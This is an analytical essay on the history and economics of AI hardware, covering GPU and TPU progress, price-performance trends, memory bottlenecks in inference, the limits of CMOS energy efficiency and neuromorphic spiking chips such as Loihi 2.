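For decades the economics favoured general-purpose chips. In 1969 the Japanese firm Busicom asked Intel for a calculator chip, and Intel chose to design one that software could adapt to other uses. This was the 4004, the first commercial microprocessor. Sales of such chips financed better ones, which found more buyers and so financed further improvements.

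Thompson and Spanuth argue that this cycle can also run in reverse. As progress slows and costs rise, buyers with large, uniform workloads switch to specialised chips, which leaves less money from the remaining buyers to fund improvements. They estimate that a new chip factory costs $7 billion, and that designing and launching each new generation of chips costs about as much again. Of 25 manufacturers at the leading edge around 2000, only three were still investing enough to stay there. As a result, computing improves quickly for applications such as deep learning and slowly for everything else.

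The official price figures probably exaggerate the slowdown, since Coyle and Hampton found 23% annual growth for CPUs over much of the same period. But their figures for 2015–2022 support the idea that computing has split into a fast lane and a slow lane. GPUs, the parallel chips originally designed for graphics, delivered 21% more computation per dollar each year, compared with 3% for CPUs. Even GPUs improved slightly more slowly than CPUs had in the previous decade. If computing has split this way, a new kind of hardware could produce a large jump for one group of users without changing the trend for everyone else.

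### Neural networks move to GPUs

The closest precedent for an abrupt gain in AI hardware came from a new use of existing hardware, the graphics processing unit (GPU). Jon Peddie Research's *How graphics became artificial intelligence* traces the steps. Around 2001, GPUs became programmable enough for researchers to try them on scientific work. In 2006, Nvidia introduced CUDA, which let programmers write ordinary code for a GPU instead of expressing their calculations as graphics operations. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, a neural network that recognises images, on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which were sold for games.

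The price of an operation on a gaming GPU had been falling gradually for years, but neural networks gained little from this until there was convenient software. A researcher who switched from a CPU could see an abrupt gain even though the hardware trend was smooth.

AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images in the annual ImageNet contest, while every other team that year got at least 25% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* counts this as a jump of three years' progress on the raw error rate, four on its logarithm and six on its reciprocal. The contest had been running for only two years, so there was hardly a trend to compare it with. GPUs were only part of the cause. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* emphasises the ImageNet collection itself, which Fei-Fei Li's group had built when few researchers believed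 that so many images would help.

The larger effect was on how much computing developers used. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated how many operations were used to train 123 notable systems. This number doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. They saw no discontinuity at the transition, and the results barely change if the new period starts in 2012. The move to GPUs therefore coincided with faster growth but no jump, although the data include only 19 systems from before 2010.

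Sevilla and colleagues found a jump in training compute in late 2015, when large companies began training models such as AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. They put these models 10 to 100 times above the existing trend in one passage and 100 to 1,000 times above it in another. The trend was steep enough that even a thousandfold jump equals less than five years of progress. They attribute the jump to corporate budgets, and say they first picked out the large-scale models by intuition, then found a statistical rule that fitted their choices.

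### The first TPU

Google's first tensor processing unit (TPU), which entered its data centres in 2015, was a chip designed for neural networks. It had a grid of 65,536 small multipliers that worked on 8-bit whole numbers, which take much less energy and chip area to multiply than the 32-bit floating-point numbers then common. Numbers passed directly from one multiplier to the next, so the chip read and wrote memory less often. Google's engineers reported in 2017 that the TPU ran Google's neural networks about 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPUs and GPUs of its day, with 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt.

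The first TPU's speed gain of 15 to 30 times would equal 8 to 10 years of progress if speed had been growing at 39% a year, the rate at which GPU price-performance grew in 2006–2015. This puts the TPU at the edge of a moderate discontinuity, and the gain came from working chips running real workloads. But Google kept the chip for its own use and published no price, so nobody outside the company could calculate its price-performance. The chip also did only inference, so it could not have contributed directly to the growth in training compute. Part of its advantage came from lower precision, which other chip designers could copy.

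### Better chips and bigger budgets

Training compute can grow because a dollar buys more operations or because developers spend more dollars. Coyle and Hampton's 39% a year for GPUs before 2015 accounts for a little under a quarter of the growth that Sevilla and colleagues found, measured on a logarithmic scale. The 21% after 2015 accounts for about an eighth. Most of the rest must have come from using more chips for longer. (The GPU figures assume 32-bit arithmetic, so they leave out the one-off savings from switching to lower precision.)

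MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* prices the same training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on hardware from three different years. The run would have cost about $9 billion trillion in today's money on ENIAC, the American electronic computer of 1946, $12 billion on Titan, the leading supercomputer of 2012, and about $105 million on rented H100s in 2026. These totals imply that computation per dollar grew by about 51% a year from 1946 to 2012 and 40% a year since. Growth in training compute sped up enormously, while hardware, if anything, improved more slowly than before.

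The estimates are rough because they assume that ENIAC ran at full speed for nine years and compare buying a supercomputer with renting single chips. Supercomputers are an expensive way to buy computation. Nordhaus estimated that one from the early 2000s cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a Dell PC. The true gain since 2012 may therefore be smaller than these totals.

Larger budgets could make a difference only because hardware had already become so cheap. In 1946 the run would have cost about 70 million times today's world GDP, but by 2012 a government or a very large company could have paid for it. A fall in the price of computation can therefore have a disproportionately large effect later, if it makes a project affordable and the project's success then attracts money. MIT FutureTech calculates that spending on training runs would exceed world GDP by 2040 if it kept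 growing at its recent rate, so at some point progress will have to depend more on better chips again.

### A revolution that did not arrive

In 2008 researchers at HP announced that they had made a memristor, a component whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. HP hoped to use memristors for fast, dense memory that would keep its contents without power. Such memory would have removed much of the delay in moving data between a computer's working memory and its storage. In 2010 the company announced a partnership with the chipmaker Hynix to manufacture memristors and expected products by 2013. In 2014 it presented them as the basis of a new kind of computer, called The Machine.

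No such product reached the market on that schedule. HP changed its plans for The Machine in 2015, and the prototype it showed in 2017 used 160 terabytes of conventional memory. The main reason seems to be that making memristors reliably, in huge numbers and at a competitive price proved much harder than making a few in a laboratory. Flash memory and conventional working memory also kept getting cheaper, with sales in large existing markets paying for the improvements.

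Thompson and Spanuth note that specialised supercomputers such as Cray's lost their appeal because general-purpose processors were improving so quickly. Likewise, if existing memory improves by 40% a year, a new type that is five times better in the laboratory will have lost its lead if it takes five years to manufacture.

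## How fast AI accelerators improve and where they stop

Steady improvement in ordinary memory helped keep HP's memristors off the market, and a rival to today's AI accelerators faces the same problem. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years, while release prices doubled only about every five years. These rates imply that a dollar bought about 41% more peak speed each year.

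### Where the gains come from

Shorter numbers have contributed more to the improvement of AI accelerators than smaller transistors. A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits, some for the digits and some for the position of the point. The 32-bit format once standard in neural networks gives about seven significant digits. The 4-bit format in Nvidia's recent chips allows only the sizes 0, ½, 1, 1½, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Software makes this format usable by giving each small block of weights its own scale. With a scale of 0.01, for example, the eight sizes cover weights up to 0.06.

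A 4-bit number takes a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit number, and multiplying it takes roughly a sixteenth of the energy, because a multiplier's circuitry grows with the square of the number of bits. However, using fewer bits can reduce accuracy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) notes that in models with more than about 6.7 billion weights, some of the values passing between layers are around a hundred times larger than the rest, and simple rounding to 8 bits then seriously reduces accuracy. Engineers avoid this by handling the outliers separately.

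Matrix units are the other big source of past gains. An ordinary processor fetches and decodes an instruction for every few multiplications, while a matrix unit multiplies whole blocks of numbers with one instruction. In a 2023 talk, William Dally of Nvidia broke down a thousandfold gain in the peak inference speed of a single GPU over ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to shorter number formats, 12.5 to matrix units and similar instructions, 2.5 to smaller transistors, and 2 to skipping some zeros.

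Most of that thousandfold gain cannot be repeated. Number formats can shrink from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1 at most, and a matrix unit can remove instruction overhead only once. The step from Nvidia's H100 to a single GPU in its GB200, two years later, already relied on other methods.

| | H100 (2022) | GB200, per GPU (2024) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of silicon in the package | 1 | 2 | 2 |
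| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion | 2.6 |
| Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 |
| Shortest floating-point format | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 186 GB | 2.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2.4 |
| GPUs joined by the fastest links | 8 | 72 | 9 |
| Power | 700 W | 1,200 W | 1.7 |

Doubling the silicon from the H100 to the GB200 accounts for a factor of 2 in 16-bit speed, which leaves a factor of only about 1.26 for denser transistors, better design and the extra power. The 4-bit format doubles the peak rate again for work that can use it. The GB200 does about 1.5 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100.

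Manufacturers can keep adding silicon to a package, but cost and power rise almost in proportion, so this does little for price-performance or energy efficiency. Transistors will keep shrinking slowly. A 2022 industry roadmap projects that the spacing between them will fall from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, which would fit about 60% more into the same area if both dimensions shrank equally. Manufacturers can also add more and faster memory, but it is expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips, and Patel and Singh cite a forecast that the shortage of the fastest memory will last at least until the end of 2027.

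Peak figures also exaggerate the gain users see. Nvidia's GB300 has 1.5 times the peak 4-bit speed of the GB200, according to TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026). In Nvidia's published results for four models in MLPerf, the industry's standard set of benchmarks, the GB300 was only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast per GPU.

### The 49% trend and its spurts

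The estimate that price-performance improves by 49% a year comes from sales records. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI added up the peak performance of the AI chips sold, divided the total by what buyers spent in constant dollars, and fitted an exponential curve to the twelve results. The data cover 24 types of chip. Epoch AI measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not count as an improvement.

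The surge after mid-2024 came from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 of 2016. That is an average gain of 49% a year over nine years, about the same as in 2023–2025.

The surge is not a discontinuity relative to the 49% annual trend. On Epoch AI's scale, an H100 delivered 0.80 units of performance per dollar in early 2023, and a GB300 delivered 2.30 in mid-2025. That is a 2.9-fold gain in two and a quarter years, compared with 2.4-fold on the trend, which put the GB300 less than half a year ahead. Performance per dollar was flat before mid-2024 mostly because buyers kept purchasing the same product while they waited for its successor.

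Epoch AI's figures use peak speeds, assign most chips a single price, and leave out the cost of servers and networks, as well as some specialised makers, including Groq and Cerebras. Their most important weakness may be that they count Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, but Google's and Amazon's at roughly what it costs those companies to obtain them. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e delivered 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025. Much of that gap is probably Nvidia's profit margin. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices by a factor of 2.5, buyers would immediately get the equivalent of 2.3 years of progress in performance per dollar without any new technology.

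Spending on AI chips has grown even faster than their price-performance. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. If price-performance improved by 49% a year, that accounts for a little over two-fifths of the 2.5-fold growth on a logarithmic scale, and higher spending for the rest.

### Why inference has improved faster than raw speed

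A language model first reads its whole prompt at once and then writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. While the model reads, the chip uses each weight for every token in the prompt, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. While the model writes, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for every new token. The roofline model gives the highest speed a chip can reach:

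speed = the smaller of *P* and *B* × *I*

where *P* is the peak number of operations per second, *B* is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and *I* is the number of operations done on each byte fetched.

An H100 needs about 295 operations per byte to reach its peak speed. When a model with 16-bit weights generates text for one user, it does two operations on each two-byte weight, so *I* is 1 and the chip runs at about 0.3% of its peak. For Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion weights, fetching the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes 0.016 milliseconds. A new chip that did the arithmetic instantly but kept the same memory would be almost no faster at this task.

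When a chip serves many users together, each fetch of the weights can serve all of them. But each user also needs a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far so the chip doesn't have to recalculate them. The chip reads the whole cache for each new token, and users with different conversations cannot share one. By Patel and Singh's formula, the cache for Llama 3 8B would reach 17 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, more than the model's weights.

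AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, depend heavily on this cache. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed recorded coding sessions on different chips in *AgentX*. In their tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 of output. A system of Nvidia B300 chips had room for 43 million cached tokens, compared with 22 million for a B200 system, although a B300 has only 50% more memory. This is probably because the model's 1.6 trillion weights, at 4 bits each, take up about 800 gigabytes on either system. Eight B200s have 1,440 gigabytes in total and eight B300s have 2,160, so the space left for the cache roughly doubles.

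This explains how inference can improve much faster than raw speed. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the finding, gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 and explains the method. Epoch AI models how many requests each chip could serve at once if every request had 262,000 tokens in its cache and about 1,000 new ones, then adds up the results for all AI chips sold to date. Blackwell chips make up about 73% of this capacity but 50% of peak compute.

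The 4.6-fold figure mostly reflects the number of chips sold. Dividing it by the 2.6-fold growth in raw compute shows that inference capacity per unit of raw compute rose about 1.8-fold. The model also doesn't account for software quality. When Epoch AI checked its predictions against Kimi K3, a large open model, a GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. Epoch AI expects slower growth from here, partly because the step from the previous generation, Hopper (the H100 and H200), to Blackwell was unusually large.

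The size of the step depends on the measure. In *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis counts how many coding agents a system can serve while meeting set response times. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports the scores for two systems. The table compares these scores with other estimates of the same step.

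| Measure | Chips compared | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Peak performance per dollar (Epoch AI) | GB300 and H100 | 2.3 |
| Modelled agentic capacity per GPU (Epoch AI's index) | GB300 and H200 | 8 |
| Agentic performance per dollar on one model (Quilici and colleagues) | B300 and H100 | 12 |
| Agents per megawatt (Wccftech) | GB300 and H200 | 24 |
| Agents per GPU (Wccftech) | GB300 and H200 | 41 |
| Low-latency throughput per megawatt, Nvidia's claim (TechBriefly) | GB300 and Hopper | up to 50 |

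The largest figures come from tests with a required response time. An older chip that can barely meet the requirement serves very few users, so a moderately better chip appears to be dozens of times better. The first transatlantic flight produced a jump in AI Impacts' data for a similar reason. The 12-fold gain per dollar is more useful for forecasting the cost of AI. That gain took nearly three years, which puts it three or four years ahead of a trend of 49% a year, and part of it reflects how little effort programmers now put into older chips.

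### What Rubin has added

Nvidia has recently begun shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Its gains in training are close to the old trend of 62% a year in speed per chip, which would have given a 2.6-fold gain over the two years between the generations. In the MLPerf Training v6.1 round, the cloud company CoreWeave trained the language model DeepSeek-V3 2.7 times as fast on 256 Rubin GPUs as on 256 GB200 GPUs. The gain on a much smaller model was 1.9-fold. CoreWeave calculated these ratios itself from the published results. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports Nvidia's claim that Rubin is up to twice as fast per GPU as the GB300.

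The results for inference vary more. Epoch AI's model predicts that Rubin will have about 2.2 times the agentic capacity of a GB300 per GPU. electrikman.ru's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026) reports gains over the GB300 of up to 2.5-fold on one model and 3.7-fold on another, on preview systems not yet generally available. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Nvidia claims up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt on agentic work. Nvidia measured this itself, and its technical blog lists the results as pending.

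An earlier test by CoreWeave shows how such large ratios can arise. It found that Rubin produced up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 at the same speed per user. 고 reports in *코어위브, 첫 '베라 루빈 NVL72' 실측 공개* that the GB200 system reached its limit at about 250 tokens a second per user, while Rubin continued to about 400. The ratio becomes very large near the GB200's limit, and beyond that limit the GB200 can't deliver the required speed. SemiAnalysis, which runs its own hardware benchmarks, said it had not verified CoreWeave's early figures.

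Software is improving quickly too. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that software tuning alone made training 20% to 85% faster on the same Nvidia chips, depending on the model. A new kind of hardware would therefore have to keep up with improvements in both existing chips and their software, and a comparison with last year's GPU results may already be badly out of date.

### Chips for inference or for a single model

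Groq and Cerebras overcome the memory bottleneck by keeping a model's weights in fast memory on the chip itself. On-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon, so a large model needs many Groq chips, and Cerebras makes each of its chips from almost an entire silicon wafer. The benefit is very low delay for each user. In March 2026 Nvidia (2026) added a Groq inference chip to the Rubin platform, so buyers of the leading system can now get this kind of specialised chip with it. Patel and Singh estimate that GPUs account for about 80% of revenue from AI accelerators.

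Specialisation can go further. In early 2026 the start-up Taalas announced a chip with one model, Llama 3.1 8B, built permanently into its circuits, and claimed it could generate about 17,000 tokens a second for each user. On the memory calculation above, an H100 serving one user could generate about 210. The claimed speed is about 80 times higher, which would equal nearly eight years of progress even after allowing for the H100's age. The cost advantage is probably much smaller, because a GPU can serve many users at once. Taalas also stored many of the weights in only 3 bits, which lowered the model's quality somewhat, and the chip is useful only as long as people want that model.

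For arithmetic alone, the remaining gain from specialisation seems to be about tenfold. In Epoch AI's 2023 study of CMOS limits, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs around 4,800 transistors. If a third of the H100's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, the chip has about 49,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. The extra transistors handle control and other overheads, which a more specialised chip could reduce but probably not remove.

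### Power

Energy efficiency has improved more slowly than price-performance. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites a 2025 study of AI supercomputers that puts the rate at 34% a year. More recent data give similar or slightly higher figures. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power doubles every ten months. If both records describe the same kind of site, computation per watt is growing by about 43% a year. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, which implies that its computation per watt grew by about 33% a year.

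If energy efficiency improves 34% a year, a new chip would have to be about 19 times as efficient as the trend predicts to count as a ten-year discontinuity. But even a very large gain in efficiency might do little to reduce the total cost of computing. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 for five years costs about $3,000 in electricity, compared with a purchase price of $30,000 in 2023. A chip with the same price and speed that used no energy would save its owner only about 9% of that combined cost, plus some of the cost of cooling and power equipment.

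Energy efficiency matters much more if developers cannot get enough power. Patel and Singh cite a projection by the International Energy Agency that AI-focused data centres will triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, which is growth of about 25% a year. With efficiency growing by 34% a year, computing capacity could then grow only about 1.7-fold a year, well below the recent 2.5-fold growth in sales. To an owner limited by power, a chip that did ten times as much computing per watt would be worth far more than the money it saved on electricity.

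### How far silicon can go

Nearly all processors use CMOS, the standard way of building circuits from silicon transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how efficient it could become by adding up the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them:

energy per operation = *Q* × *N* + *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

They assumed 4-bit arithmetic at ordinary temperatures and gave each quantity a range.

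| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| *Q*, energy to switch one transistor | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| *N*, transistors switched and wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| *C*, capacitance of the wire | 20 to 200 picofarads per metre |
| *L*, average length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| *V*, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lowest value of *N* is for a bare multiplier of 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch in each operation. The highest value allows for control circuits. The energy lost in the wires is proportional to the square of the voltage, so going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut it by a factor of 49. At the geometric midpoint of the ranges, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation.

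The researchers then drew values at random from the ranges many times. The resulting distribution was centred on 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They converted this to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, which is 207 times the efficiency of the H100. They therefore give even odds that progress in CMOS efficiency will end before another 207-fold gain. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so gains from 40-fold to 1,000-fold are quite plausible.

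At 34% a year, a 207-fold gain takes 18 years, so the trend would end in about 2040, with a wider range of about 2035 to 2046. 4-bit arithmetic has more room to improve. The GB200 performs about 8 × 10¹² 4-bit operations per joule, and the estimated limit is about 560 times higher, which would take 22 years to reach from 2024. The gap is larger for 4-bit arithmetic because the estimate assumes that halving the length of a number makes operations four times as efficient, while Nvidia's chips have only doubled their speed with each halving.

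Physics sets a more basic limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If a 4-bit operation erased 30 bits, one for each switch in the most economical multiplier, Landauer's limit would allow about 10¹⁹ operations per joule, roughly 2,500 times the CMOS estimate and more than a million times the efficiency of a GB200. No technology would close this gap completely, because storing a bit reliably probably takes ten to a hundred times the minimum energy.

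Developments since 2023 suggest that the estimated limit could be too low or too high. SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin has a matrix unit for 3-bit numbers, which are shorter than Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu assumed. By their rule, going from 4 bits to 3 would raise the limit by a factor of about 1.8. But the limit may also be too high, because the estimate covers the wires inside an arithmetic unit and leaves out moving data to and from main memory, which Patel and Singh see as the main constraint on language models.

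The study's own figures show that this omission could be serious. It estimates that reading main memory takes about 5 picojoules per bit, or 20 picojoules for a 4-bit weight. An operation at the CMOS limit would use about 0.0002 picojoules, so a chip would have to use each weight nearly 100,000 times before the arithmetic took as much energy as fetching the weight. Unless memory also becomes far more efficient, gains in real systems will slow long before transistors reach their limit.

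The estimate also excludes analog, optical and in-memory computing, circuits made from new materials such as carbon nanotubes, and reversible circuits, all of which could in principle do better. Reversible circuits recover most of the energy they use instead of losing it as heat, and in theory they can avoid even Landauer's limit because they do not erase information. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu left these out because engineers have found them very hard to build in digital CMOS.

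## Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips store weights beside the units that use them, as a nervous system does, which avoids much of the work of fetching them. They compute mainly when a signal arrives. Most run spiking neural networks, whose units send a brief pulse only when a stored value crosses a threshold.

### How a spiking chip works

The most common kind of spiking unit is called leaky integrate-and-fire. At each time step, the unit loses a fixed fraction of its stored value and adds any new input. If the total reaches a threshold, the unit fires, meaning that it sends a spike and resets its value to zero. *SymbolicLight V1* (Liu, 2026) describes a language model that uses these units with a 5% loss per step and a threshold of 1. With a steady input of 0.4, the stored value goes from 0.4 to 0.78 to 1.14, so the unit fires at the third step. If the steady input is only 0.04, the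 unit never fires because its stored value levels off at 0.8.

Every spike is the same size, so a unit that receives one adds the connection's weight to its stored value, with no multiplication. A silent unit requires even less computation. It corresponds to a zero in *x* when an ordinary layer computes *Wx*, so the chip can skip the column of weights that the zero would have multiplied.

Recent measurements come mostly from Loihi 2, a research chip that Intel introduced in 2021. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip with 120 small cores, each with its own memory and room for up to 8,192 units. When a unit fires, its core sends a message over a grid of links to the cores that hold the receiving units. The cores work independently within a time step and wait for one another before starting the next.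 Loihi 2 can also send whole numbers instead of simple spikes, but the receiving core then has to multiply.

Sending messages can slow a neuromorphic chip even when it has little arithmetic to do. *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha, 2026) predicts the length of a time step from whichever job takes longest: updating units, adding weights, reading memory, carrying messages over the busiest link, or synchronising the cores. The predictions closely matched the measured times.

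### When silence saves energy

Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, each connected to 1,000 units in the next layer. Reading an 8-bit weight from a small memory nearby and adding it might take 0.1 picojoules, a little more than Dally's figures imply for the reading alone. The 1,000 reads and additions for each spike would then take 100 picojoules. The spike also has to be sent as a message. If the message is 64 bits long, sending it would take about 30 picojoules across a chip, or 640 to another chip, based on Dally's figures.

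A conventional design does all million additions, but it uses less energy to send each value. It sends values in a fixed order, so it can pack eight 8-bit values into 64 bits, whereas each spike needs an address. The table shows how many times less energy the spiking design would use.

| Share of units that fire | Messages free | Messages within a chip | Messages between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
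| 100% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 2% | 50 | 40 | 12 |

If the layers are on different chips, the spiking design uses more energy than the conventional one once about a quarter of the units fire.

The chip's workload depends on the number of spikes in the whole calculation. A network that needs values from 0 to 15 might represent each value by the number of spikes a unit sends over 15 time steps. If a tenth of the units fire at each step, each unit sends 1.5 spikes on average, and the chip does 50% more additions than a conventional design. In *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) halve the number of steps by using negative as well as positive spikes, and set more of the small values to zero.

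Circuits also use energy while idle. If this added 10,000 picojoules to both designs, the 40-fold saving in the table would fall to 9-fold.

GPUs gain much less from silent units. According to *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (Richter, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPU threads work in lockstep and GPU memory is best at delivering long, continuous blocks, so scattered zeros are hard to skip without wasting capacity.

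### From Carver Mead to Darwin Monkey

The American engineer Carver Mead founded the field in the 1980s. He noticed that the physics of transistors could imitate that of nerve cells. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) describes a filter that can be built from two analog components, while a digital version takes dozens of logic blocks. Some researchers still use analog circuits, as Mead did, now often with analog memory devices, but the largest neuromorphic systems are digital.

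IBM developed TrueNorth under an American military research programme and announced it in 2014. It had a million digital neurons and 256 million connections, and ran on 65 milliwatts. IBM has since retired it. Its loose successor, NorthPole (2023), runs ordinary neural networks rather than spiking ones, and has all its memory on the chip, interleaved with the arithmetic units.

SpiNNaker2, developed in Dresden and Manchester and sold by the company SpiNNcloud, simulates neurons on many small general-purpose processors. Intel built Hala Point, the largest Loihi 2 system, for Sandia National Laboratories in 2024. Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey in 2025 and named it after the macaque because its number of neurons approaches that of a macaque's brain.

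| Chip or system | Size | Power |
|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | 430 mm², 1 million neurons | 0.065 W |
| Loihi 2 | 31 mm², about 1 million neurons | 2.3 W |
| SpiNNaker2 | 8.8 mm² | 0.7 W |
| NorthPole | about 800 mm², no spiking neurons | about 42 W in a language-model test |
| Hala Point | 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, 1.15 billion neurons | up to 2,600 W |
| Darwin Monkey | 960 chips, over 2 billion neurons | about 2,000 W |
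| Nvidia H100, for comparison | 814 mm² | 700 W |

IBM's NorthPole chip tests whether spikes are necessary, because it doesn't use them. IBM reported that it processed about 25 times as many images per joule as a 2017 Nvidia GPU made with a similar manufacturing process. If energy efficiency improves by 34% a year, it would have risen by a factor of 5.8 in the six years between the two chips, so NorthPole was about five years ahead of the trend on this task. The gain came from keeping data close to the arithmetic circuits and using low-precision numbers.

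### The brain's 20 watts

Measured by power per neuron, Hala Point and TrueNorth are far less efficient than the human brain. Advocates of neuromorphic computing often point out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, which is roughly 0.2 billionths of a watt for each of its some 86 billion neurons. Hala Point at full power uses about 10,000 times as much per neuron, and TrueNorth used nearly 300 times as much. The gap per connection is wider still, because a neuron in the brain has thousands of connections and one in Hala Point has about 110.

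Power per neuron is a poor measure of useful work, however. Neurons in the brain typically fire a few times a second, while a chip can update its units many thousands of times a second. Energy per result would be a better measure, but it depends heavily on which result is measured. The brain of someone typing 40 words a minute uses about 30 joules per word. At the earlier estimate of 210 tokens a second, an H100 running Llama 3 8B for a single user uses about 3 joules per token, and much less when it serves many users at once. The comparison is rough because the brain is also doing a great deal else at the same time, and the person's writing may well be better.

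The brain uses much less energy to learn than a large language model does. A brain running at 20 watts for twenty years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Patel and Singh cite an estimate of 1,287,000 kilowatt-hours for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which is nearly 370 times as much. But this comparison leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain and the millions of people who can use one trained model.

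It is also unclear which features of the brain a chip would need to copy. *The importance of space and time in neuromorphic cognitive agents* (2019) says the reasons for the energy gap are still being investigated, and stresses that nervous systems compute with noisy analog parts in continuous time. Loihi 2 and Darwin Monkey copy the brain's sparse signals and local memory, but they are digital, so they do not copy its analog physics.

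A chip that copied the brain would still use energy for communication. Katti and colleagues cite estimates that the cortex's grey matter uses about 3 watts, with 1.67 watts going to communication and 0.05 watts to computation. Much of the rest goes to changing the connections between neurons.

### What the theory allows

Spiking chips cannot solve problems that ordinary computers cannot. An ordinary program can simulate a chip by updating its units one at a time, and the program's work grows in proportion to the number of updates and of connections that carry a spike. This slowdown is polynomial, so the extended Church–Turing thesis still holds.

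Any gains from neuromorphic chips involve trade-offs between energy, time and space. *On the computational power and complexity of Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) classifies problems by how much of each a spiking network needs to solve them. A chip that gives every unit its own circuit or memory can update many units at once, which saves time but takes more silicon, and not updating silent units saves energy.

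The energy saving grows with network size only if the share of active units falls. If a tenth of the units fire at any size, the saving stays at tenfold. If a network of *n* units needed only √*n* of them to be active, the saving would be 100-fold at 10,000 units and 1,000-fold at a million. An ordinary program could also keep a list of active units and skip the others, though each scattered memory access would use more energy. So even in this favourable case, the chip's advantage over a well-written program would probably stay a constant factor as the network grew.

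Loihi 2 uses less energy per operation than a GPU but needs more silicon. Katti and colleagues list its peak efficiency as 15 trillion operations per joule, about 2.7 times the H100's 5.65 trillion. But matching the H100's peak speed would take 117 Loihi 2 chips, with about 4.4 times as much silicon. Intel's manufacturing process for Loihi 2 is also somewhat older. Since silicon is a large part of a chip's cost, Loihi 2 could easily have worse price-performance despite saving energy.

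Designers can also trade space for time within the chip. Timcheck and colleagues calculate that if the cores for a neural-network layer sit in a simple rectangle, congestion makes the running time grow faster than the size of the layer. Other arrangements keep running time proportional to layer size but take up more of the chip.

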